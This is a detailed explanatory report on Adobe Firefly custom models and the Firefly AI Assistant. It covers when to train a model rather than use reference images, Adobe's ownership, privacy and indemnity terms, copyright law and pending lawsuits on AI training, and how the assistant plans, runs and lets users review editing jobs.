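Several facts support this objection. Studio Rx got its first 20 images from references. Adobe has added two ways to keep a character consistent without training. Someone who trained a custom model on Image Model 4 in March has not benefited from any later improvement, while someone using reference images can switch to a better general model the day it comes out.

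The main argument for training on several pictures, instead of using one as a reference, is that a single picture doesn't define a style. Suppose the reference is a drawing of Ruskit at dusk, with a low horizon and a lot of violet. The violet may be typical of the illustrator, or it may only be there because the sun is setting, and one drawing isn't enough to tell which. In a set of 20 drawings of different places and times of day, the violet appears in a few, while the illustrator's uneven ink line appears in all of them and can be identified as part of the style. This is why Adobe asks for a training set with a consistent style.

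A small calculation shows how much the extra pictures help. Imagine 50 incidental features, such as violet light or a low horizon, each of which appears in 30% of the illustrator's drawings, independently of the others. The average number that appear in all of n drawings is then:

50 × 0.3ⁿ

With one drawing, the model could mistake 15 features for part of the style. That number falls to about 1.4 with three drawings, 0.1 with five, and practically zero with ten. These figures assume that features are independent, but real ones aren't. Violet light and long shadows tend to occur together, for example, so the true number falls more slowly.

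The calculation supports the reply but also shows its weakness, since most of the benefit comes from the first few pictures and some general models accept several references. A model trained on millions of other pictures can also guess, as a human illustrator would, that the violet comes from the dusk.

Besides ruling out accidents, the example drawings have to show how the style treats different subjects, such as crowds, water, buildings or night scenes. Twenty drawings can cover many more of these than three can. The argument for training is stronger for a house style than for a single character, because a style has to work for any subject, while a sheet with front, side and back views can show most of a character's features.

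Malca and colleagues applied their extra step to six methods that all train on the user's images, so their similarity scores show which kinds of training work better, not whether training works better than giving a general model a reference image. A fair comparison would have to give both methods the same drawings and prompts. Otherwise a custom model with 20 images might do better than a general model with one simply because it had more images.

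The illustrator can run a small version of this test:

1. Choose ten prompts, five close to the training drawings and five for unusual scenes.
2. Generate two pictures per prompt with the custom model, and two with a general model that has as many of the same drawings as it accepts.
3. Pair the pictures by prompt, which gives 20 pairs, and shuffle the order within each pair.
4. Ask someone who knows the character well to choose the better likeness in each pair, and then the picture that follows the prompt better.

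If the two methods were equally good, one would still often win 11 or 12 of the 20 pairs, but one would win 15 or more only about 4% of the time. Two pictures from the same prompt have a lot in common, so even 15 is only a rough guide. At current prices, the custom model's part of the test costs 700 credits, including training.

It makes sense to try the general model first, because that part of the test needs no training. If it already draws Ruskit well enough for the book, the illustrator can save the 500 credits. If the fox is right but the ink line keeps coming out smoother and more ordinary, that is the kind of problem training on 20 drawings is most likely to fix.

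### Which method suits which job

The recommendations below follow from how the methods work and from the limited evidence above, since no published test covers all of them.

| Job | Try first | Consider instead |
|---|---|---|
| A single character | Several reference images in a general model | A custom model, if details drift or the character will appear in a long series |
| A house illustration style | A custom model with 10 to 30 varied drawings | An open-weight LoRA, if the style has to remain available for years |
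| A photographic look | A custom model, for food, places and other subjects without people | Style references, for a short campaign or a look that is still changing |
| A film studio's catalogue | Firefly Foundry | Separate custom models, for testing one character or style before a larger contract |

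## Ownership, permission and copyright

The illustrator who drew Ruskit owns the drawings, and training a custom model on them doesn't change that. But the pictures the model generates may have no copyright of their own, and a stranger could try to train a second model on the same drawings. The illustrator's contract with Adobe binds only the two of them. Claims by or against anyone else depend mostly on copyright law, which differs from country to country.

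### What the customer owns

Individual subscribers agree to Adobe's General Terms of Use. In the version of 3 October 2025, Adobe (2025) defines a user's content as whatever they upload to its software or create with it, and the user keeps all rights to that content. Adobe receives a licence to copy, store and adapt the content to run the service for the user, but not to use it in Adobe's own advertising.

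The ownership clause begins "As between you and Adobe", so it covers only those two parties. Adobe won't claim a generated picture, but it can't promise that the user has copyright in the picture or that nobody else has a claim to it. In separate terms for its generative AI features, in force since 23 April 2026, Adobe (2026) warns that copyright may not protect a user's output and that other users may generate the same or similar output.

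Neither document specifies who owns a trained custom model. Adobe keeps ownership of its software and services, and the delta weights are useless without them. The illustrator can therefore use the Ruskit model and control who else uses it, but has nothing they could sell or take to another company. When a subscription ends, users have 30 days to move their content out before Adobe may delete it.

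Adobe also bans the illustrator from using Firefly's output to train other AI systems. Someone who wants an open-weight LoRA as a backup would need to train it on the original drawings, not on pictures from Firefly. Read literally, the ban also covers training a Firefly custom model on Firefly pictures, which Studio Rx did with its cartoon characters. Adobe promoted that project, so it evidently doesn't object, but the clause contains no exception for this use.

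A user who submits a picture to Firefly's public gallery gives Adobe a permanent, irrevocable licence to use the picture and its prompt for marketing. Adobe may also let other users generate their own pictures from them, so the illustrator should keep Ruskit out of the gallery.

Enterprises have similar ownership rights. Under Adobe's current enterprise terms for generative AI, the customer keeps its rights in its input and owns the output (Adobe, 2026).

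### Privacy and the promise not to train

On its product page for individuals, Adobe promises that custom models are private by default. It also promises to use uploaded images only to train the customer's own model, never Firefly's general models. Goyal said in the launch notice that Adobe would not share a custom model without the user's consent.

The General Terms support the promise about training by barring Adobe from training generative models on a user's content "except at your specific request", and they give a custom model as an example of such a request. They make another exception for pictures submitted to Adobe Stock. If the illustrator sells some Ruskit drawings there, Adobe may use them to train Firefly under the separate agreement for Stock contributors.

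People at Adobe may still be able to look at "private" images. Users can normally opt out of having Adobe analyse their content to improve its products, but the opt-out doesn't apply to betas. Anyone who uses a beta agrees that Adobe may analyse their content, including by having people review it. The only way to refuse is to stop using the beta.

Custom models are still in beta for individuals, so the clause matters to anyone with confidential work. An illustrator who has promised a publisher to keep an unannounced character secret should ask the publisher before uploading drawings of it. If users send Adobe examples of their work as part of a suggestion, Adobe may use that feedback for its own business without paying or crediting them.

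In its 2025 enterprise terms for generative AI features, Adobe (2025) promised not to train generative models on a customer's data without written consent, except for that customer's sole benefit. The same terms allowed Adobe to process input and output to make its AI features more accurate and reliable. The 2026 version, in force since 31 July according to Adobe's *Main Terms* (2026), contains neither clause.

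Adobe may still make the promise in another part of the enterprise contract. Adobe's *Firefly Legal FAQs* (2024), written for enterprises, also describes training on a customer's images as only for that customer's benefit. But a 2024 FAQ is a poor substitute for a contract term, so a company should find the promise in its own signed agreement before uploading anything valuable.

### Who pays if someone sues

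Suppose a publisher prints a generated picture of Ruskit, and another artist claims that it copies their fox. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover certain legal claims against another party. If the publisher had one from Adobe, Adobe would provide lawyers to defend the publisher and pay at least part of any damages.

Adobe offers indemnity only to team and enterprise customers on a Creative Cloud Pro Plus or Edition 4 plan that includes it. Individual users get no indemnity and must cover Adobe's losses and reasonable legal fees if a claim arises from their content.

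Individuals also get the service "as is", with no warranty that it will work or that its output won't infringe anyone's rights. Adobe warns in its terms that beta versions may have bugs that cause data loss. It limits its total liability to $100 or the last three months' fees, whichever is greater, which would be $210 for someone who pays $70 a month. A person whose trained model disappeared, as one forum user reported in May, could expect little under the contract, though consumer law in some countries may give users more.

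Adobe states on its business website that users may use output from beta features commercially unless it says otherwise in the product. An illustrator can therefore sell a book containing generated pictures, but bears the legal risk.

For customers who do have the indemnity, Adobe will defend claims that a picture directly infringes copyright, trademark, publicity or privacy rights. It will also pay damages that a court awards or that Adobe agrees to in a settlement. The 2026 terms exclude several kinds of claim that could easily come up in design work:

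- Claims that arise from changes to the picture, even changes made with Adobe's own software.
- Claims that arise from combining the picture with other material, or from the context in which the customer uses it.
- Claims over a picture based on an image or other non-text input that would have infringed someone's rights on its own.

The same terms cap Adobe's liability at $10,000 for each picture or group of related claims. In the United States, a court can award statutory damages of up to $30,000 for each infringed work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, provided the owner registered the copyright in time. The customer could therefore have to pay most of the damages. Large companies may have negotiated a different cap, since Adobe told enterprises in 2024 that the limit for similar claims in their existing contracts would apply.

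Adobe offers no additional indemnity for a custom model. Under the enterprise terms for custom models, the customer's only cover is any indemnity included in the separate Creative Cloud licence used to generate pictures. Under that indemnity, the training images count as the customer's input, so the exclusion for infringing input also applies to them.

If one of the publisher's 20 training drawings contains a badger copied from another artist, and the model reproduces that badger, Adobe probably won't cover the claim. If the base model adds somebody else's cartoon character to the background, and the training drawings contained nothing like it, the indemnity may apply. In a dispute, it could be hard to tell whether a resemblance came from the training drawings or the base model, because the base model and the delta weights together produce every picture.

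Adobe's indemnity may not cover the teams version of custom models, which is still in beta. Adobe's October 2024 list of features eligible for indemnity excluded anything labelled "beta", along with models from other companies (Adobe, 2024). A forum user quoted a similar warning from an Adobe page in *Many features still in Beta?* (2024). Adobe has published a newer list, *Firefly IP Indemnification* (2025), so a team that needs cover should ask Adobe to confirm in writing whether custom models qualify.

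| Customer | Status of custom models | Indemnity for their output |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Beta | None |
| Team with an indemnity in its plan | Beta | Probably none during the beta |
| Enterprise with an indemnity in its Creative Cloud licence | Regular product | Yes, except for claims caused by the training images |
| Enterprise without one | Regular product | None |

### Training on another artist's work

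The most common objection to custom models is that a user can upload someone else's pictures. Adobe's rules forbid users from submitting material protected by other people's rights without permission, or input intended to produce something "substantially similar" to another person's copyrighted work. Subramaniam told Digital Camera World that Adobe expects users to own what they upload.

To see how well Adobe can enforce these rules, suppose a stranger saves 20 pictures of Ruskit from the illustrator's online portfolio and tries to train a character model on them.

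Before training starts, users must confirm that they have the necessary rights to the pictures. Adobe's instructions don't mention any proof of ownership, such as sketches or a contract, so a dishonest user can simply agree. But a false confirmation breaks their contract with Adobe and may make them responsible for Adobe's legal costs. This risk should concern an advertising agency more than a hobbyist.

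The Verge asked Adobe what else would stop people from ignoring the confirmation. Adobe spokesperson Frankie Tobin replied that Firefly checks every uploaded image for Content Credentials and blocks any image whose creator has used them to opt out of AI training (Weatherbed, 2026, *Adobe’s AI image generator can now be trained on your own art*).

This is the only measure of the four that can stop training automatically, but it works only if the artist has set the preference beforehand. According to Adobe's *Content Credentials generative AI training and usage preference* (2025), the artist needs a verified name or a connected social media account to set it, and the software then embeds the preference in each file. Most pictures online don't have one, and a screenshot creates a new file without the embedded data. Adobe can sometimes recover lost credentials from its own cloud, but Tobin didn't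 say whether Firefly tries this before training.

The preference also restricts the artist, who can't upload a marked picture to Adobe Stock or use it as a style reference in Firefly. Firefly would presumably also block the artist from training a custom model on it, since Tobin described no exception for the owner. An illustrator who wants both protection and a custom model can mark only the copies they publish and keep unmarked originals for training.

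The request has little effect outside Adobe. In September 2025, Adobe listed only Firefly and Spawning, which builds opt-out tools for artists, as supporting it. The stranger could still train a LoRA for an open-weight model at home.

Adobe hasn't published how many custom models it checks or removes in its regular reviews, or how reviewers decide whether a user owns the pictures. A reviewer would probably recognise Mickey Mouse, but would have no obvious way to know that Ruskit belongs to someone else.

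The illustrator could report the model to Adobe under its copyright procedures. But other users can't see a private model, so the illustrator may not learn that it exists until suspicious pictures appear online.

Each picture's metadata records the custom model, which could help the illustrator show that a suspicious picture was generated with one rather than drawn by hand. The record doesn't reveal which images trained the model, and it is lost if the metadata is removed. Adobe's terms forbid removing it, but it is also lost when someone takes a screenshot or a website strips metadata.

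So the stranger would probably succeed, as long as the portfolio pictures carried no opt-out request. But Adobe hosts every custom model, so it can delete an infringing one once it knows about it. People who distribute open-weight models lack this advantage, because nobody can recall a LoRA file that thousands of people have downloaded.

Subramaniam told Digital Camera World in March that Adobe was using the beta to get feedback on "ways to improve those protective measures as we look towards GA" (general availability). Custom models for individuals are still in beta. In its October instructions, Adobe asks for much the same confirmation as it did in March, and it doesn't appear to have announced a new safeguard for custom models since the launch.

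### Why copyright protects a fox but not a style

US copyright protects a particular expression, such as a drawing, but not the idea or method behind it. An artist can't own the combination of watercolour, uneven ink lines and a muted palette, even if people immediately recognise it. If they could, the first person to paint in a new manner could stop everyone else from painting that way for decades.

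In its July 2024 report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office considered artists' complaints that AI systems could imitate their styles. The Office took the concern seriously but did not recommend a new right to protect style. It noted that other laws may help in some cases, such as when a seller uses an artist's name misleadingly.

It can be hard to tell imitating a style from copying a picture. In 1976 Saul Steinberg drew a cover for The New Yorker that showed a few Manhattan blocks in detail and the rest of the world as a narrow strip beyond them. A film studio later used a similar view, facing the other way, on its poster for *Moscow on the Hudson*. In 1987 a federal court ruled that the poster infringed Steinberg's copyright. The studio was free to use the idea of a New Yorker's view of the world, but its artist had also copied the way Steinberg drew particular buildings and arranged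 the scene. The court treated the similarity in style as part of the evidence of copying.

A style model's new picture of a harbour in the illustrator's ink and watercolour probably doesn't infringe anything, but one that reproduces the composition and details of one of the illustrator's own harbour scenes probably does. Overfitting makes such copies more likely, so it is a legal risk as well as a technical fault.

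Characters can have much stronger protection. In a 2015 case about replicas of the Batmobile, a federal appeals court asked three questions:

1. Does the character have physical as well as conceptual qualities?
2. Is it recognisable as the same character whenever it appears?
3. Is it especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression?

Ruskit has a physical appearance, and years of consistent drawings help with the second question. The third is harder because many picture books contain animals in raincoats, so the fox's long muzzle, markings and personality would matter more than the coat. If Ruskit qualifies, another person could infringe the copyright by drawing the fox in an entirely new scene, and character models are made to produce such images.

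Even if copyright didn't protect Ruskit as a character, it would still protect each drawing. The stranger copies those drawings when saving and uploading them, before Firefly has generated anything. A legal exception may excuse that copying.

A photographer usually owns the copyright in a portrait, but the person in it may have a right to control commercial use of their face. In the United States, this right of publicity comes mainly from state law. The United Kingdom has no general equivalent, but a celebrity can sue if customers would wrongly think the celebrity endorsed a product, as Rihanna successfully did against Topshop over a T-shirt. An enterprise that uses Adobe's option for photoshoots of real people may therefore need permission from both the photographer and the person photographed.

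### Copyright in the generated pictures

The illustrator may be unable to stop others from copying a picture that Firefly generated, because US copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, when it refused copyright for an image that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had credited solely to an AI system. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal a year later.

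Most people who use Firefly contribute more than Thaler said he had, but the Copyright Office doesn't consider a prompt sufficient for copyright. In its January 2025 report on copyrightability, the Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts don't give users enough control over how the system expresses their ideas, even when users rewrite a prompt many times.

The Office also recognised that a person can hold copyright in their creative edits to a generated picture and in the arrangement of pictures and text in a book. In 2023 it protected the text and arrangement of Kris Kashtanova's comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the individual images, which came from Midjourney.

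A person's own work can also remain visible in the output. The Office later registered another picture by Kashtanova, who had drawn it by hand and then used an AI system to make it look realistic. Copyright protected the parts of the drawing that were still visible.

The last principle might help someone with a custom model, but the match isn't exact. The system preserved the outlines of the one drawing Kashtanova supplied, whereas the custom model generates a composition that appears in none of the illustrator's 20 drawings. An illustrator who also uses a sketch as a reference image has a better argument, because the sketch's layout may be visible in the result.

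Copyright in the original drawings may also protect the illustrator. If it covers Ruskit as a character, someone who copies a generated picture of Ruskit may infringe it, even if the picture has no copyright of its own. A generated landscape in the same style has no such protection, so a character model is legally safer than a style model for an artist who wants to prevent copying.

The illustrator of a picture book should keep the original drawings, sketches and edited files, with their dates. When registering the book's copyright in the United States, the illustrator has to disclose AI-generated material that makes up more than a trivial part of it.

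In Britain, by contrast, a 1988 statute gives 50 years of copyright to works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. Courts have rarely applied it, and it is unclear how such a work can meet the usual originality requirement. The government asked in a December 2024 consultation whether to abolish the rule, so depending on it is risky for a business.

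### Where the lawsuits stand

Courts have not yet settled whether companies may train image generators on copyrighted pictures without permission. In the United States, the main defence is fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying. Judges consider, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

The illustrator Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023. In August 2024 the judge let the central copyright claims continue, including the argument that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of training images in some form. At that stage the judge decided only whether the claims were plausible, so the artists still had to prove them.

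In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The studios' complaints show generated pictures of characters such as Darth Vader, the Minions and Batman. These cases are more relevant to character models than Andersen's, because the studios can point to recognisable characters in the output and don't have to rely on similarities of style. None of the lawsuits had produced a ruling on fair use for an image generator by the start of 2026.

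In two earlier decisions about language models, both from June 2025, judges in California found that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. But the authors who sued Anthropic hadn't claimed that its model gave users copies of their books, and the judge in Meta's case stressed that better evidence of market harm could lead to a different result. Neither decision would clearly protect a model that someone trained specifically to reproduce another artist's character.

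The Copyright Office discussed such a model in a report on AI training that it released in pre-publication form in May 2025. It said that training a general model on a large and varied collection is often transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose, which favours fair use. Its example of the opposite extreme was an image model trained further on pictures from a popular animated series to generate the series' characters. The stranger would be doing something very similar with Ruskit. The report doesn't bind judges, but it suggests that fine-tuning on someone else's character is harder to defend than general training.

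In the United Kingdom, the High Court decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI on 4 November 2025. During the trial, Getty had dropped its main claim, which concerned training, because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. The judge rejected the claim that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy", because its weights didn't store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over some generated images containing its watermarks, and later received permission to appeal on the copyright question.

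The ruling doesn't establish that training on copyrighted pictures is lawful in Britain, and it concerned a general model trained on an enormous collection. A court could reach a different finding about delta weights that had memorised one of 20 drawings, and uploading the drawings would still mean copying them.

### What "commercially safe" covers

Adobe has advertised Firefly as commercially safe since its launch, and bases the claim on its use of licensed and out-of-copyright training images. Adobe also says, on a page about its approach to generative AI, that it pays Stock contributors for this use and, unlike many competitors, doesn't collect training images from the open web.

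In its 2024 FAQ, Adobe defined "designed to be commercially safe" as an approach intended to reduce the risk of copyright infringement and similar problems, which is less than a guarantee. Licensed training data reduces that risk because a model trained on fewer images of protected characters is less likely to reproduce one, but an accidental resemblance is still possible.

Critics have also questioned the training data. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of the images used to train Firefly came from AI generators, including Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded them to Adobe Stock, which accepts AI-generated pictures. Adobe replied that its moderators check all Stock submissions, including the small share made with AI, for things such as trademarks, recognisable characters and artists' names.

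Adobe had licences from the people who uploaded those pictures. But if Midjourney had learned from artists' work without permission, Firefly benefited indirectly from the practice that Adobe criticises. The report therefore weakens Adobe's ethical claim more than its legal one. Some Adobe Stock contributors had already objected in 2023 that Adobe never gave them a separate choice about training, although their agreements allowed Adobe to train on their work.

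Licensing also depends on people being honest about what they upload. In Creative Bloq's *Adobe Firefly was supposed to be the safe AI option*, published on 15 November 2026, Ian Dean described complaints that people had uploaded AI versions of other artists' work to Adobe Stock as their own. Adobe took action but said that a resemblance doesn't prove copying.

Dean's main concern was the growing number of partner models in Firefly, from companies such as OpenAI, ByteDance and Kling. Adobe's claims about training data apply only to its own models. Its documentation explains the difference, but Dean argued that users should see it when they generate a picture. That is reasonable, because a user who switches models in a menu may not realise that the legal position changes too.

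Under its generative AI terms, Adobe treats partner models as third-party services, offered "solely as a convenience" and under the partner's conditions. Adobe promises that its agreements prevent partners from training on users' content. So if the illustrator animates Ruskit with a partner's video model, the drawings should stay out of that company's training data. However, Adobe offers no assurance about how the company trained the model.

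Adobe's product page misleadingly describes custom models as safe for business and "trained on licensed and public domain content", which is true only of the base model's training data. The customer uploads the rest of the data, which has the most influence on the character or style. A custom model trained on stolen drawings isn't commercially safe, however carefully Adobe chose the base model's data.

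### Where individuals can train a model

Adobe limits training by jurisdiction but doesn't list where individuals and eligible teams can use it. Under the General Terms, Adobe may also block particular features in certain countries, and users in China have to buy separate versions of its products.

Forum users in Iowa, Montreal and the United Arab Emirates were denied training with an error message that Adobe hasn't publicly explained. The message also directed them to Model Inventory for any models that other people had shared with them, so a person who can't train a model may still be able to use someone else's. Before buying a plan or extra credits, users should open Custom Models in Firefly to check whether their account allows training.

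## Project Moonlight and the Firefly AI Assistant

A custom model generates pictures, but someone still has to crop them, fit them to different formats and send them to a client for approval. Adobe developed a separate product, Project Moonlight, for this kind of work. It is a chat interface where the user describes a goal in ordinary language and the system works towards it with tools from several Adobe applications. Adobe let more people into Moonlight's private beta in March 2026, when it also opened custom models to individuals.

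Developers call this kind of software an agent. A language model breaks a request into steps, runs other programs to carry them out and uses the results to choose the next step. In March, Adobe said Moonlight drew on the user's files and libraries, which are collections of colours, logos and other material that a designer reuses. Users didn't have to train anything. Adobe presented Moonlight and custom models in the same post but didn't describe a connection between them.

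### From social media to general production

Adobe first showed Moonlight at its MAX conference on 28 October 2025, mainly as a tool for people who post on social media. In the keynote, Adobe called it an assistant that "acts like a social strategist", according to Digital Camera World's *Adobe is creating a chatbot with Lightroom and Instagram integration*. It would let users ask how well their accounts were performing, what kind of post worked best and what to make next. The Shortcut's *Adobe Firefly gets huge upgrade with custom AI models and generative speech* (2025) described it as potentially useful but at a very early stage.

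Adobe's *Our view on Agentic AI* (2025) compared Moonlight to the conductor of an orchestra. Adobe planned for it to coordinate assistants for images in Photoshop, video in Premiere and photography in Lightroom. The first private beta covered only the early stages of a project, when people develop ideas and make first versions.

By March 2026, Adobe's description no longer mentioned linked social accounts or performance figures and focused on taking a project from concept to completion. Adobe hasn't explained the change, but many more of its customers do repetitive production work than need advice on what to post.

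On 15 April, Adobe (2026) announced the product under a new name, Firefly AI Assistant. In a blog post from the same time, *Introducing Firefly AI Assistant*, Adobe called it "the evolution of Project Moonlight". Adobe still presented social media work as a job for the assistant, but as one example among many.

The public beta opened on 27 April to subscribers on Creative Cloud Pro and the larger Firefly plans. Since 1 October, every paid Creative Cloud plan has included access, and some people with free accounts can try a limited version. The assistant was still in beta in November.

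### How the assistant relates to the Adobe Creative Agent

The Adobe Creative Agent plans and carries out the work, and Firefly AI Assistant is the chat interface for using it in Firefly. On 18 June, Adobe (2026) released public betas of an AI Assistant, running on the same agent, for Premiere, Photoshop, Illustrator, InDesign and Frame.io, its service for reviewing creative work.

These assistants do more specialised jobs. The Premiere assistant can sort footage and rename clips in bulk. The Illustrator assistant can make 50 versions of a file from a spreadsheet, and the InDesign assistant can update the text and styling of every layout to match a new brand guide. AI Assistant in Photoshop is also separate from Firefly AI Assistant, which runs only on the web.

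In 2025 Adobe described a coordinator directing several specialists, but in 2026 it described one agent behind all the assistants. Adobe hasn't published the system's design, so the change may be technical or only a different way of presenting the system.

Adobe also offers its tools inside other companies' chatbots. David Wadhwani, who runs Adobe's creative business, suggested in Axios' *Adobe brings agentic AI to Firefly, with Claude next* (2026) that this could attract new customers. By June, people could use Adobe tools in ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but only Firefly AI Assistant has the full set.

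### Tools and skills

A tool performs one operation, such as removing a background or correcting a photograph's brightness. Adobe wrote in *Firefly AI Assistant now available in public beta* that the assistant would reach "60+" tools during the beta rollout, so some may not have been available on the first day. The tools include Auto Tone, Generative Fill, Remove Background and Vectorize.

A skill is a ready-made sequence of steps for a common job. Adobe's skills include editing a batch of photos, retouching portraits, building mood boards and placing a design on a product. In June, Adobe (2026) added skills for creating a logo and colour palette, turning product photos into short videos, and drawing a storyboard and generating video from it.

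Users can start a skill with a command such as "/batch-edit-photos". If they describe the job instead, the agent may pick a suitable skill. They can also ask it not to use one.

In April, Adobe promised that users would be able to create their own skills. As of 10 November they still couldn't, according to Adobe's *Firefly AI Assistant FAQ*. That day Adobe released a beta of Firefly Graph, which partly makes up for this by letting users build their own repeatable workflows. It appears to be the product of Project Graph, which The Next Web's *Adobe’s new Firefly AI assistant* described in April as a visual editor for connecting AI models, Adobe tools and effects.

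### One job, from request to finished files

Suppose the illustrator has finished the picture book about Ruskit and wants to announce it. The cover is a slightly crooked scan of a painting, 3,000 by 4,000 pixels. The illustrator uploads it and writes, "Clean up this scan, make versions for Instagram posts and stories, and send them to my publisher for review."

Adobe hasn't published a complete record of a real job, but from its descriptions this one would go roughly as follows:

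1. The assistant asks for missing details, such as whether the posts should be square.
2. It writes a plan: straighten the scan, correct the tones, make a square and an upright version, add the title in matching graphics and share the results.
3. The illustrator reads the plan and deletes the tone correction, because the muted ochre is intentional.
4. The agent calls the tools one by one. Each call is a structured request with the name of a tool, the file and the settings. Auto Straighten levels the scan, tools from Photoshop change its shape, and tools from Express produce the graphics.
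5. The illustrator notices that the square version cuts off the fox's tail and asks for a different crop.
6. The assistant saves the files to the illustrator's Creative Cloud storage and shares them through Frame.io. If the publisher asks for a larger title, the assistant can read the comment and make the change.

The upright version shows why the plan is worth reading. Instagram stories are 9:16, so a picture 3,000 pixels wide has to be about 5,333 pixels high. Generative Expand, which extends a picture beyond its edges, would have to generate about 1,333 rows of pixels, a quarter of the finished image. Cropping to the same shape would instead remove a quarter of the painting's width. Adobe's social media skill can use either method, and an illustrator may strongly prefer one for a cover.

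Adobe promises that the results stay "fully editable", because the assistant works with the file formats of Adobe's applications. The illustrator could then open a file in Photoshop and move the title by hand. The painting itself would be no easier to edit, since a scan is a flat image with no separate layer for the fox.

### Where the user can stop or change the work

On 10 November, Adobe added Plan Mode, which lets the user edit and approve a plan before work starts. Before then, users could already follow the steps, answer questions and redirect the assistant partway through. Plan Mode is optional, and a user who lets the agent run on its own may not notice a bad decision until the picture is finished.

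On the same day, Adobe added a model selector. By default, the agent chooses an image or video model for each job, and it may choose a partner model, which Adobe's claim of commercial safety doesn't cover. For client artwork, it is therefore better to pick a Firefly model for the session.

The November update also brought the assistant into Firefly Boards, where it can help arrange mood boards and storyboards on the shared canvas.

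Adobe also previewed "always-on agents" that would do recurring work while the user is away, such as sorting new files, checking their quality or preparing them for different channels. Constantin (2026) reported in *Adobe’s Firefly agent now plans the work and picks the AI model* that the agents would reach beta in early 2027 and that users would set the goal and review the plan first. Approving a plan once is a weaker check than looking at every picture. If the plan contains a bad cropping rule, the agent could apply it to hundreds of files before anybody notices.

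### What reviewers found

Weatherbed tested the beta for The Verge in *Adobe’s conversational AI agent is a mediocre design intern* and liked its explanations more than its pictures. When Weatherbed asked it to clear the clouds from a photo of a cat at a window, the assistant described the scene, named the Photoshop and Lightroom tools it would use and explained each step. Weatherbed couldn't watch the edits as they happened, but thought the commentary could teach people some basic editing.

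When Weatherbed asked the assistant to turn a picture of two cocktails into a social media advertisement for a bar, it asked which platforms the advertisement was for and listed the usual pixel dimensions. It couldn't split a JPG into layers, so it offered two other ways to separate the objects. It also recognised some of its mistakes. When the chosen method failed to produce transparent cutouts, the assistant reported this and switched to masks and cropping.

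The pictures were less impressive. Some had colours that were too vivid or changes that didn't blend into their surroundings, and a request for a new hair colour and a woodland background also altered Weatherbed's face slightly. Changes to lighting worked better than adding new objects. Weatherbed judged the results good enough to convince a casual viewer, but said that for people with established design skills, using the assistant was like "babysitting a new intern". Canva's rival agent explained less and produced somewhat weaker results.

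AppleInsider's reviewer had a worse experience. They rejected repeated attempts at a graphic and finally used a screenshot to show what they wanted. The result came close but still needed a fair amount of work in Illustrator.

Both reviewers tested versions released before Plan Mode, and each tried only a few tasks. But they found the same weakness in the finished work, and approving a plan wouldn't fix a badly blended edit. The assistant currently seems best suited to routine changes that the user can check quickly.

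### What it costs

At first, Adobe gave eligible subscribers free daily credits for the assistant. Since 1 October, most of its generating and editing actions have used the credits in the customer's plan. The number of credits varies by action, and users can see it only after the action is complete, by pointing at an icon.

The September version of Adobe's *Firefly AI Assistant FAQ* gave one example, a black-and-white edit of a portrait that used five credits. At that rate, the 25 monthly credits of a current Photoshop subscription would cover five edits. If each photo in a batch also used five credits, 100 photos would use 500, as many as training a custom model.

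Corrections can use additional credits. If every attempt used five credits, a picture that needed three corrections would use 20. Adobe describes its rates as introductory, so they may change.

### Does the assistant replace skilled work?

The Next Web said creative professionals might see the assistant as "the automation of their craft". After the November update, Hale (2026) asked in *Adobe Firefly is becoming more of a hub for routine work* whether people would now use Photoshop and Premiere less.

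Adobe replies that the user moves up to a different job. Adobe's *The age of creative agents* (2026) describes "the rise of the creative director", who sets the direction while the agent handles production. Ely Greenfield, a technology chief at Adobe, made a similar argument to Axios, saying that generative AI and agents continue a long move towards "higher and higher level tools", so that people no longer have to change every pixel themselves. Adobe also points out that professionals choose which tasks to hand over and can still edit the results by hand.

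Adobe acknowledges that learning its tools has long shaped how people work, but argues that it also kept others out. A bookseller who needs one poster probably shouldn't have to learn Illustrator first. Adobe calls Firefly an "onramp" to its professional tools, so it evidently hopes some of these beginners will move on to the full applications.

This explains who makes the decisions better than it explains who gets paid. A campaign needs only one creative director, but it may have employed several junior designers to resize pictures and cut out products. Many designers also learn the trade by doing those tasks. Adobe cites its survey of more than 16,000 creators, in which 85% said the final creative decision should always be theirs, but that result doesn't measure how the assistant affects their work.

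The reviews suggest that skill still matters. Weatherbed could see that an edit didn't blend in, and AppleInsider's reviewer knew how to finish the graphic in Illustrator. A beginner might have accepted both results as they were. If the assistant improves, fewer jobs will need a skilled user to correct them, and Adobe has a strong commercial reason to improve it. The Next Web reported that investors doubted whether Adobe could keep selling separate applications while cheaper rivals such as Canva, which has more than 260 million monthly users, added AI.

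### Saved preferences are not a trained model

In April, Adobe promised that the assistant would learn each user's favourite tools and tastes over time. In September, it still stored only the preferences that users asked it to save. In November, Adobe began to roll out memories, which the assistant can add by itself during a chat. Users can change or delete them.

The assistant receives the user's preferences with every message, but only the few memories that seem most relevant to the request. If the illustrator saves the preference "Use muted colours and leave space for a title at the top", the effect should be much the same as typing that sentence each time, and the image model's weights don't change.

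The characters, products and brand guidelines that users have been able to save since November are harder to classify. Elements, which Adobe put into private beta in June, also lets people save a character, place or object and reuse it in new pictures. Adobe hasn't explained what either feature stores, but it describes no training step, so the software most likely passes saved pictures or descriptions to a general model as references.

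A custom model works differently, because its delta weights change how the model responds to every prompt:

| | Preference or memory | Saved character | Custom model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Adobe stores | Text or settings | Probably pictures or a description | Delta weights |
| What it changes | The request | Probably the request | The image model |
| How the user corrects it | Edits or deletes it | Not documented in detail | Trains a new version for 500 credits |
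| Use with another image model | Yes | Probably | No |

A preference is therefore more convenient than a custom model but, like any prompt, usually less precise about a style.

### Can the assistant use a custom model?

Adobe hasn't documented a way for Firefly AI Assistant to select or train a custom model. The assistant's FAQ and the *Firefly AI Assistant overview*, both updated on 10 November, don't mention custom models. Adobe's October instructions for custom models list the Firefly website and several applications as places to use them, but not the assistant.

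The assistant may still be able to use a custom model. It runs on the Firefly website, where custom models are available, and the new selector lets people choose a model for a session. Adobe doesn't say whether a user's own models appear there, but an illustrator who has trained one can open the selector and check.

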